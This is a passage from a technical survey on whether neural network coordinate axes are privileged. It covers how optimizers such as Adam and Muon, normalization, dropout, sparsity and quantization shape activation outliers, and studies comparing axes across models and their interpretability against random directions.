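They measured this with kurtosis, the average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴ over samples x with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They treated the coordinates of one token's vector as the samples, then averaged the result over many tokens. If every feature has a random direction, the kurtosis should be about 3. One can draw a random direction by drawing each coordinate independently from a bell curve and rescaling the vector, so each feature adds bell-curve values to the coordinates. The sum of these values also follows a bell curve, which has a kurtosis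 of 3. By contrast, a vector with 1,280 coordinates of which only one is nonzero has a kurtosis of 1,278. A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore evidence of special axes, but a value of 3 doesn't rule them out, since features on the axes would also give 3 if their strengths followed a bell curve.

The kurtosis of their model was far above 3, so they tested possible causes in turn. Replacing LayerNorm, the obvious candidate in the architecture, with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates left the tails as heavy or slightly heavier, and the model predicted text as well as the original.

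Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had proposed rounding as another cause. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, 100 + 0.1 gives 100. A model could avoid this by storing large and small features in different coordinates. But Elhage and colleagues found that rotating the trained RMSNorm model's weights barely changed the model, so rounding doesn't make the native axes important once training is over.

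It could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with random rotations. The "shared rotation" model applies the same rotation whenever a layer reads from the stream and reverses it whenever a layer writes back. All layers then compute in one set of axes, while the stream stores its numbers in another. The "independent rotations" model uses a different random rotation for every read and every write, so no two layers share axes. After small differences early in training, both models reached the same loss as the ordinary one.

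In both models, the kurtosis of the stored stream was almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, the vectors were as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model once they were rotated into the layers' axes, so the large values follow the axes in which the weights are stored. The additions in the stream, where rounding would matter, happen in axes with no special statistics. In the independent-rotations model, the vectors entering the MLPs were only slightly heavy-tailed, mostly in early layers. A single layer therefore produces little of the effect, and large outliers need many layers that write in the same axes.

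Adam was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, and it acts along the axes of the stored weights, as the shared-rotation result requires. Elhage and colleagues therefore considered it the likely cause. They had reasoned by elimination and had not trained a model without Adam, so they did not rule out another mechanism.

### Replacing Adam with SGD

In 2024, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which also passes the rotation test. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

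They consider the case proved, and it nearly is for this model, since changing the optimizer removed the outliers. But SGD and Adam differ in more than how they treat axes. For example, they differ in how fast small gradients change the weights. Training with scalar-Adam and measuring kurtosis would separate the effect of axis treatment from the effects of the other differences. *S2D* (2026) cites a finding that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers.

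McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, suggest how Adam keeps large coordinates large. Each output matrix has one row of weights that writes to a given stream coordinate. Let w be all the rows that write to one coordinate, and g their gradient. The quantity

G = −⟨w, g⟩ / ‖w‖²

is the rate at which the gradient makes these weights grow in proportion to their size. Weight decay shrinks them at a rate λ, so they keep their size only if G is at least λ. For the large coordinates of Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million parameters, G was about 0.0001 and λ was 0.01. The raw gradient was thus about 100 times too weak to maintain them. After Adam's division by √v, which amplifies small but persistent gradients, the force exceeded λ for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

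The measurement doesn't explain which coordinates become large. Adam makes the set of axes special, but reordering the coordinates doesn't change how it works, so it has no built-in bias toward any particular axis. Which axes carry the outliers depends on chance. In a 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate was 207 with one random seed and 263 with another.

### Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient's running average, G = UΣVᵀ, and replaces all the singular values in Σ with 1, so the step is along UVᵀ. If G is rotated to GRᵀ, its decomposition becomes UΣ(RV)ᵀ and the step becomes UVᵀRᵀ, so the step rotates with G. For the one-row gradient (1, 0.1), Muon steps along (0.995, 0.0995) in both frames. *Muon-C* (2026) likewise shows that rotating a matrix's rows or columns only rotates Muon's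 step in the same way.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 top-scoring language models, and every one with a disclosed optimizer used a variant of Adam or Muon. Models trained with Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), which names Kimi K2 as a model trained with a version of Muon.

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each and measured the excess kurtosis of the activations.

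| Optimizer for embeddings | Optimizer for other matrices | Normalization gains | Projection after the embedding | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | one per coordinate | no | 1,819 |
| Adam | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 1,575 |
| Muon | Muon | one per coordinate | no | 361 |
| Adam | Muon | one per coordinate | yes | 703 |
| Adam | Muon | one shared | no | 67 |
| Adam | Muon | one shared | yes | 0.04 |

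Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings changed little. The residual stream starts as a column of the embedding matrix, so the two share axes. The projection, a learned matrix between the embedding and the stream that is initialized as a rotation, separates their axes much as the built-in rotations did in the 2023 experiment. In the last row, Muon trains every matrix that touches the stream, and no coordinate has its own gain. The result held when Park and colleagues trained this version on a trillion tokens.

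The table also shows that Adam isn't the only cause, since sharing one gain had a larger effect than changing the optimizer of the embeddings. The next matrix can absorb such gains in a finished model, but they still affect training. Suppose a weight w multiplies a coordinate that already has the gain γ, so the model depends only on u = γw. If the slope of the loss with respect to u is g, a small step of gradient descent on both numbers changes u by about

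−η(γ² + w²)g.

The factor in brackets is 2 when γ = 1 and w = 1, and 4.25 when γ = 2 and w = 0.5, although u is 1 in both cases. Coordinates with large gains therefore learn faster, even under an optimizer that passes the rotation test. Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model with one shared gain, so separate gains aren't necessary for outliers either.

Passing the rotation test is not enough to prevent large outliers. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo, which Singh lists among the optimizers that pass the test, had the highest. One possible reason is that these models follow the OLMo 2 design, which normalizes the output of each sublayer, and unequal gains there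 privilege the axes whatever the optimizer is. Raising the learning rate also raised the ratio for every optimizer.

The evidence from fine-tuning is also mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth. Adam's scaling of each coordinate is still the best-supported cause of outliers in the residual stream, and normalization gains probably contribute.

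### Dropout

Dropout sets each coordinate of a vector to zero with probability p during training and divides the others by 1 − p, so the average stays the same. The choice is independent for each coordinate, which breaks the rotation symmetry. Suppose the next layer reads a feature from the vector h as w·h. Dropout adds noise to this reading with variance

p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ².

If a feature of strength 1 and the unit vector w both lie along the same axis, the sum Σ hᵢ²wᵢ² is 1. If h and w both spread evenly over n coordinates, each term is 1/n² and the sum is 1/n. At a dropout rate of p = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.33 for a feature on one axis and 0.033 for a feature spread over 100 coordinates.

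Dropout in the residual stream therefore privileges the native axes by pushing features away from them. The kurtosis test could miss this, because many features spread in different patterns add up to roughly a bell curve. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal size to every coordinate would not privilege the axes, since the noise in w·h would depend only on the length of w. Models don't apply dropout after training, so it leaves the finished architecture's symmetries unchanged.

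### L1 and L2 penalties

An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights or activations, so rotating them doesn't change it. The same is true of weight decay. An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, so rotation can change it. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 penalty of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it is about (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of about 1.41. Singh notes that among norms that raise each entry to a power, only the one that uses squares is unaffected by rotation.

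An L1 penalty on activations favors putting features on the axes if they are rare, but it can favor other directions if they are common. Suppose two features of strength 1 are each present with probability p, independently of each other. If they lie on the axes, their average penalty is 2p. If they lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the penalty is √2 when either one is present alone and also when both are, because they add up to (√2, 0). The average is then √2 · p(2 − p), which is larger than 2p only if p is below about 0.59. Most features that researchers look for in language models are rare, so the penalty favors putting them on the axes.

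### Training with sparse weights

A stronger way to single out axes is to require most weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

Rotating the stream would break this constraint. A 45-degree rotation turns the row (2, 0), which has one nonzero weight, into (1.41, 1.41), which has two. In general, only reordering coordinates, flipping their signs and, where normalization allows it, rescaling them preserve the number of zeros. Each neuron can read and write only a few stream coordinates, so a concept spread over many of them would take many neurons to use.

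Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models use RMSNorm because the centring in LayerNorm would turn a zero coordinate into a nonzero one. RMSNorm's gains don't make the weights less sparse, since multiplying a column of weights by a number leaves its zeros in place. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at several points, which singles out the axes directly. Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as they made the weights sparser.

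One of their circuits selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks, and another responds positively to double and negatively to single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as a key coordinate and the second as a value coordinate, and copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. The zeros in the weights make individual key and value coordinates meaningful units, which they aren't in an ordinary head.

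The smallest circuit for a task was about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse transformers than in an ordinary model with the same loss, averaged over 20 simple tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single nonzero weights are interpretable far more often in these models than in ordinary ones. But some units still serve several purposes, and the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Weight-sparse training can force the axes to carry meaning at small scale, but ordinary training doesn't come close to doing so in the residual stream.

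### Low-precision numbers and deliberate rotations

Quantization stores weights and activations in fewer bits to make a model smaller and faster. A simple 4-bit scheme divides every number in a vector by a common step s, rounds each result to a whole number from −7 to 7, and then multiplies by s. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so the error depends on the choice of axes.

Suppose a vector has 1,024 coordinates, one equal to 100 and the others around 1 in size. To fit the largest value, the step size s has to be about 14.3, so every ordinary coordinate rounds to 0. A rotation that spreads the outlier evenly adds about 3.1 or −3.1 to each coordinate. The largest value is then between 6 and 7, so s falls below 1, and rounding preserves the information in the other coordinates with moderate errors.

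Methods such as QuaRot therefore rotate the residual stream before rounding. Park and colleagues applied QuaRot to a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Adam. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rotations reduced its perplexity on encyclopedia text (lower is better) from 14,476 to 16.6. So the stream's native axes were unusually bad for low-precision storage, and the model could work without them. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model had a perplexity of 45.9 without rotation and 14.4 with QuaRot.

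The accuracy a model loses when quantized is a poor measure of how privileged its axes are. Vlassis and colleagues compared models that had the same validation loss before rounding. Among their 1.5-billion-parameter models, those trained with Muon had the smallest outliers but the lowest average accuracy after 4-bit rounding, at 47.8%, compared with 62.5% for Adam and 63.9% for Shampoo. Errors also build up across layers, which the size of the outliers in one layer doesn't capture.

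This approach is limited in the MLP's hidden layer, because a rotation of the hidden activations can't be merged into the weights before the activation function. Quantization methods can rotate these activations only after the activation function, with an extra operation at runtime, and then merge the reverse rotation into the matrix that maps back down. *SmoothRot* (2025) finds that the most extreme outliers, often above 1,000, occur mainly in the inputs of that matrix, and rescales each coordinate before rotating. This reduced the outliers more than 30 times as much as QuaRot alone.

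## Whether separately trained networks end up with the same axes

To test whether an axis has the same role in two separately trained networks, researchers check whether single units in one behave like single units in the other. Unusual statistics along the native axes are not enough to show this.

### Matching units under rotation

The order of a network's units is arbitrary, so researchers comparing two networks have to match up their units. They give both networks the same inputs, record every unit's activations, and pair the units whose activations correlate most.

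A high correlation isn't enough to show that two networks share the same axes, because networks that represent similar information will match to some degree in any axes. The researchers therefore apply a random rotation to one network's activations and match the units again. If the native axes are arbitrary, the rotation should leave the match unchanged on average.

Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Each unit in A then has a correlation of 1 with a unit in B. If we rotate A by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two units equally, and its correlation with either of B's units has a magnitude of only 0.71. If B had represented the same information along axes at a random angle to A's, rotating A would be as likely to improve the match as to worsen it.

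*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) also rotates the activations part of the way. Any rotation Q is made up of turns in perpendicular planes, and Qᵅ makes each turn through a fraction α of its full angle, so α = 0 gives the native axes and α = 1 the random ones. If the match falls steadily as α grows, the native axes are special.

The result can depend on the matching rule. If each unit is matched to its best partner in the other network, several units can share the same partner, which makes wide networks look more similar to other networks than they are. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two three-unit networks have nothing in common, yet both match a six-unit network perfectly under this rule. Their own rule, soft matching, gives each network the same total weight, split evenly among its units, and assigns one network's weight to the other's so that the average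 correlation is as high as possible. It scores both matches at 50%. When the networks are the same size, soft matching pairs their units one to one.

Researchers can also search for the rotation that gives the best match, which shows how much better the units could match if the network had used other axes. They have to choose partner units and rotations on one set of inputs and score them on another, or chance correlations will inflate the result.

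### Why units before an activation function should match

Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, the units of two networks must match. Let z_A and z_B be the vectors that a layer of each network feeds into its activation function. The networks match linearly at that layer if z_B = Tz_A + a for every input in the data, where T is a matrix that loses no information and a is a constant vector.

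If A and B have an exact linear match at two adjacent layers, the theorem shows that every unit of A that the task uses in the earlier layer has its own partner in B. A ReLU unit counts as used if the data falls on both sides of its bend and the next layer depends on its output. With ReLU, the partner's input is a nonzero multiple of the original unit's input. With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU given by log(1 + eᵗ), the two inputs are equal.

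The proof works because such a linear map can't erase or move a bend. Suppose A's units receive z₁ and z₂, and B's receive (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. These inputs match linearly, since one pair is a rotation of the other. Now hold z₂ at 1 and raise z₁ from −2 to 2. A's outputs bend once, at z₁ = 0, while B's bend at −1 and 1. A's next layer takes weighted sums of these outputs, so it can bend only at 0, while B's next layer bends at −1 and 1. No linear map can turn one into the other. For the next layers to match, B must have a unit that bends where z₁ = 0, so that unit's input must be a multiple of z₁.

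The minimum number of matched units depends on how hard the task is. Yamins and Nayebi define m as the smallest number of units in a layer that a network of a given architecture must use to reach a given loss. If network A reaches that loss with d units in the layer, at least a fraction m/d of them match units in the other network. For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 600, at least 60% of the units match.

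A second theorem assumes a linear match only between the networks' final layers. If every layer is also minimal, meaning that no unit duplicates what other units compute, then the earlier layers match linearly too, for all weights except a set of probability zero.

Real networks may not meet these conditions, because they can have redundant units and separately trained networks match only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi prove versions that tolerate small errors, but nobody has calculated the constants in them for a standard architecture, so they don't predict how many units should match in practice. Training could also favor the exceptional weights, though Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this. They think the argument probably extends to GELU, but the theorems don't cover the gated layers of most current language models.

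Yamins and Nayebi also describe image networks, trained from different random starting weights, that match almost linearly before each activation function and much less closely after it. They take the drop as a sign that the activation functions perform a necessary part of the computation. The drop also suggests that many units have no exact partner in the other network, because ReLU would preserve the match if every unit's input were a positive multiple of its partner's.

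For transformers, they conclude that MLP units and attention heads should match across separately trained networks, but that residual stream coordinates need not, because no activation function acts on them directly. They use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes when comparing residual stream coordinates in an earlier study of vision transformers.

### Image networks

Khosla and Williams compared pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. The further they rotated one network's activations, the worse the two networks matched, in both early and late layers. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures, and when one had learned to sort photographs into 10 classes and the other into 100, so these networks share their axes to some extent.

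However, the match is far from complete. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, paired the units of separately trained image networks one to one and found that the average match stayed well below 1 even when they made the networks 32 times wider. For all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. This is compatible with Khosla and Williams's result, which compares native axes with rotated axes in the same pair of networks, because a raw matching score also depends on how varied the units are. If most units in an untrained network respond to similar things, many pairs will match well.

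Brown and colleagues also rotated the layers of a trained classifier just before the activation function, froze them, and retrained the rest. The error was similar to that of a network whose frozen layers had random weights. So each network depends on its own axes, as in the similar experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, but different networks can use different axes equally well. When Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another and froze them, the later units of the two networks matched much better. The axes that later layers use therefore depend partly on the early layers.

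*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) extended the comparison to the brain. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes of vision and hearing networks, and of the brain's sensory areas, match other systems better than random axes do, and come much closer to the best achievable match than the axes of language models do.

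*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks have neurons selective for particular classes, even without information about which classes matter to humans. The importance of faces, places and food to humans may therefore not explain why the brain has separate responses to them. The paper hypothesizes that class-selective axes improve performance on the task, given constraints such as activation functions.

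### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues tested the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, each with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. Three were versions of Mamba, which has no attention layers. The theorem about bends gives no reason to expect shared axes in these residual streams.

They first compared a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with the other models and with a second copy trained from a different random seed. Each model read the same 627 sentences, and they averaged each unit's activations over the tokens of a sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens' activations were orders of magnitude larger than the rest and inflated the results. They then paired each unit in one model with the unit in the other that it correlated with most strongly, positively or negatively,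 and scored the pairs on held-out sentences.

The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference averaged 0.021 and was positive for all 12 pairs. Two Pythia models that differed only in their seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but it fell by about the same amount after rotation. So similar models have more in common overall, but not noticeably more along their axes.

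Most of the match does not depend on the native axes, since a randomly rotated model still reaches 0.25. Each unit has hundreds of candidate partners, and one of them is likely to correlate with it moderately well. The native axes add only about 8%, but this difference appears in every pair, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Brain responses and linguistic features

De Varda and colleagues then replaced the second model with brain recordings from nine people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. The scanner measured blood flow in small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. The team paired each voxel in the brain's language areas with the best-matching unit in a language model. The correlation fell from 0.065 with native axes to 0.054 with random ones in one experiment, and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. It fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

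These correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. Even for the most reliable voxels, the average correlation between a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions was only 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.13 in the second. The advantage in the second experiment became marginal when the researchers paired units by signed correlation, which doesn't accept strong negative matches. They trace this to an artifact in the late layers of the largest GPT-2 model.

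The third comparison used properties that people can name. Some targets were distinctions between correct and incorrect endings on made-up words, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and true and false category statements, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems". Others were human ratings of how strongly a word relates to each of six senses, and of how pleasant, arousing and controllable its meaning is. The table gives the native axes' advantage in matching each target with a single unit, and the score of the best rotation.

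| Target | Native axes minus random axes | Models where native axes did better | Correlation with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best rotation scored higher than the native axes for every model and every target. De Varda and colleagues checked whether this was only because each target had its own rotation. They fitted a single rotation to all the targets at once, and its scores differed from the separate rotations' scores by at most 0.015. However, the targets cover only 23 separate properties and the models have hundreds of axes, so one rotation can give each property its own axis. The high scores show that the models represent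 these properties along definite directions, and that these directions mostly don't coincide with native axes.

Matching a whole model is a harder test because one rotation has to fit hundreds of target units at once. The best rotation still did far better than the native axes. With brain data, the native axes came closer to the best rotation, covering about a third of the distance to it from random axes. Across all voxels in the language areas, the correlation in the first experiment was 0.037 with random axes, 0.044 with native axes and 0.057 with the best rotation. In the second experiment, the correlations were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. Noise in the recordings limits how high any of these scores can go.

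### Sparse readouts and growth during training

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the native axes differ in practice from rotated ones. They trained linear readouts, which predict a property such as grammatical correctness from a weighted sum of the units, and measured the kurtosis of the weights. Kurtosis is high when a few units have most of the weight. In every model, it was higher in the native axes than after random rotations.

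The researchers suggest that concentrating a property on a few units reduces interference between properties, but they did not test this. They also fitted the readout themselves, and the model's own layers may read the stream differently. The result is still consistent with the matching scores, because a property can be spread over several units, with no single unit representing it well, and still depend on far fewer units than it would in random axes.

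The advantage of the native axes was larger at the end of training than at the start in Pythia models of all five sizes tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It was measured at 29 points in training by comparing two models with different seeds. The average advantage was 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. It grew fastest after about 60 billion tokens. In the four larger sizes, the matching scores peaked early, fell and partly recovered, while the advantage of the native axes grew slowly.

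Most of the advantage therefore comes from training. De Varda and colleagues mention Adam as one possible source, and propose that MLP neurons could also shape the tuning of stream coordinates. A coordinate that gets most of its input from a few neurons will respond to similar things as those neurons, and will recur across models if they do. This would connect their result to the theorem about bends, which covers neurons but not the stream. Nobody has tested whether the stream coordinates that match best across models are the ones that get most of their input from a few neurons.

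### A near-random rotation between models

McCann (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. He compared nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models that were trained from different seeds and have 512 coordinates in their residual streams. For each pair, he found the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's, and concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation.

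His practical evidence is that a sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations badly. From the third layer on, the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. After he rotated the activations by R, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of their variance. The models therefore represent much of the same information in different directions, and a single rotation can translate between them. This agrees with Oskin's finding that two models trained from different seeds use nearly unrelated directions for the same concepts.

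The rotation aligns individual features less completely. The activations of an autoencoder feature in the two models had an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer.

McCann also reports that the autoencoders trained on different models contain very similar output directions, with an average cosine above 0.9 in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models, because among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.16. However, the cosines would also be high if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and changed little during training, in which case they would not be evidence about the models.

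Two of McCann's tests of R can't tell a random rotation from shared axes. The first measures the distance between R and the identity matrix I. For 512 coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 1,024 − 2 × (the sum of R's diagonal entries).

The diagonal entries of a random rotation add up to about zero, which gives a distance of 32.00. McCann measured 31.99. But the distance would also be about 32 if two models had exactly the same axes in a different order and with random signs, which are the differences that Adam allows, because the diagonal entries of R would still add up to about zero.

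The second test compares R's eigenvalues, which lie on a circle in the complex plane, with those of random rotations. A random reordering of 512 coordinates, with or without sign flips, would also pass, because its eigenvalues are spread almost evenly around the circle.

In his third test, McCann looked for the reordering closest to R and found a distance of 29.6, where perfectly shared axes would give zero. At that distance, a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other have an average cosine of about 0.14, which is also about the size of the largest entry in a row of a random 512 × 512 rotation. The residual streams of these models therefore don't share their axes one to one.

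The test is too coarse to rule out a weak preference, though. If the average cosine between partners rose by 0.01, the distance would fall by only about 0.17. De Varda and colleagues compared native and rotated axes directly and found effects of roughly this size, but in correlations rather than cosines. They tested five sizes of Pythia, including the 70-million-parameter model that McCann studied.

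The measurements are therefore compatible. The rotation between two models is nearly random, but their native axes share slightly more content than chance would produce, and this excess grows during training. Both studies also find that a fitted rotation aligns the models far better than the native axes do. The two results conflict only if McCann's claim of a uniformly random rotation is taken literally, because the native axes would then have no advantage.

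The distance of McCann's rotation matrix from the identity is informative within a single training run, where each coordinate keeps its place. Between checkpoints at step 3,000 and step 143,000, the last step, the distance was 16.8 in a middle layer, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72. A model thus keeps much of its coordinate system for most of training. An autoencoder trained on one of the two checkpoints still failed on the other until McCann rotated the activations, and even then it explained only 73% of the variance. Someone who finds a meaningful coordinate in the residual stream can therefore expect something similar at that position later in the same run, but has little reason to expect it there in another model.

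## Whether single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions

Whether people can interpret a neuron is a separate question from whether it recurs across networks. Two networks can share an axis that nobody can interpret, and a neuron with an obvious meaning can appear in only one network. An MLP's architecture makes its neurons a privileged basis, but a random direction could be just as easy to describe, since features in the toy models were often spread over several neurons.

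### What a fair comparison needs

If you examine enough neurons, you will find one with a recognizable meaning. Finding one is evidence that the neuron axes are special only if random directions in the same layer are less interpretable. Randomly rotating the layer's activation space is a good control because it gives as many new directions as there are neurons. If the neuron axes are arbitrary, the neurons and the rotated directions should be equally interpretable on average.

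A fair comparison takes the neurons and the directions from the same layer, because people find some layers easier to describe than others. It also accounts for the number of candidates. If one direction in 100 matches a nameable concept by luck, 256 directions will contain two or three matches and 10,000 will contain about 100. Showing only the best 20 from each set will then make the larger set look better, so the researcher should use sets of equal size or sample from them at random.

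Comparing neurons with random directions also requires a way to score how interpretable each one is. A person can judge whether the inputs that activate a unit most strongly have something in common. A program can compare the unit's activations with human labels for the data. A language model can write a description of the unit, which another model then uses to predict its activations. A score based only on the strongest activations ignores most of the inputs that a unit responds to.

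Many studies compare neurons with directions that another method extracted from the activations, but not with random directions. The extracted directions can be easier to interpret than neurons even if neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. Such a study tests whether neurons are the most interpretable units available, which a privileged basis doesn't guarantee.

### Judging the strongest images by eye

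Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared units with random directions in image classifiers, including a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. (A convolutional network applies the same small detectors at every position in an image.) For each unit, they looked for the images that activated it most, among images the network had not trained on. For a random direction v, they looked for the images with the largest dot product between v and the layer's activation vector.

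The images that most activated a single unit looked related, and so did the images that most activated a random direction. One unit in the digit network picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole holds the semantic information. They pointed to word embeddings as a similar case.

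Szegedy and colleagues based this on a few rows of images that they judged by eye. They did not score the images or count how many units and directions gave a recognizable pattern.

### Counting units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgment with a score. They built a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colors, materials, textures, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. They scored each unit of a convolutional network as follows:

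1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Mark the regions where the activation exceeds the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labeled with the concept by the area that is either marked or labeled. This ratio is called the intersection over union.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio is above 0.04.

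A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is a ratio of only 0.04. If the marked and labeled areas are the same size, that means about 8% of each overlaps with the other. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

They applied this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that recognizes scenes, which has 256 units. After a random rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. They also tried partial rotations, using the method that Khosla and Williams later used to compare networks, and the number of concepts with a detector fell further as the rotation grew.

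The rotation doesn't make the layer less useful, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked this by training in the extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and retrained the layers above them, with and without a random rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also repeated the detector count with ten random rotations on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors dropped significantly in both, and by more in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

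The count includes only concepts on the list, so it misses any neuron or rotated direction whose clear meaning is not listed. It also includes each concept only once, so 20 rotated directions that all respond to sky add one to the total. The number of rotated directions that match a concept may therefore have fallen by less than 80%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activations, while Bau and colleagues scored activations over the whole dataset. The images that activate a direction most strongly can share one clear feature even when the images that activate it less strongly show a mix of features.

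Suppose one neuron responds to dogs with activations of up to 10, and another responds to cars with activations of up to 8. The direction halfway between them reaches 7.1 for dogs and 5.7 for cars. If at least eight dog photographs activate the first neuron above 8, the eight strongest images for the mixed direction all show dogs, and a person looking at them would call it a dog detector. But the marked regions would also include many cars. If half of the marked area shows cars, the intersection over union with "dog" can't exceed 0.5, even if the marked regions cover every dog.

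Zhou and colleagues found that, for most concepts, the best neuron matched the concept better than the best rotated direction did, judging by both the score and the top images. For heads, the top images of one rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its score over the whole dataset was lower.

A random direction can also look meaningful because a trained network gives similar images similar activation vectors. If the images of each digit form a tight cluster in activation space, one cluster will lie furthest along almost any direction, so the images with the largest activations along that direction will come from the same cluster and share properties. Random directions should therefore pass Szegedy and colleagues' test in any network that groups similar images together, whether or not its axes are special.

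So Network Dissection is the better evidence, and it suggests that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. It doesn't show that the activation function alone makes them so, because other features of training changed the number of concepts with a detector. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to the scene network, that number fell significantly, although accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suggest that batch normalization whitens the activations, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the algebra, since batch normalization rescales each coordinate separately and so treats the native axes as special. Whatever the reason, an operation that treats the axes as special can leave fewer of them with a recognizable meaning.

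### Asking people about neurons and learned directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three experiments comparing neurons with directions from non-negative matrix factorization in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. This method approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, one of which contains the directions. It suits activations taken after a ReLU, which are never negative.

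They chose 80 neurons in each network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten dictionary elements from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the element that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or the element and nine that did not, and had to pick which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

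| Experiment | Network | Correct answers, neurons | Correct answers, dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Second, contrast images matched by subject | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Third, contrast images matched by subject | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

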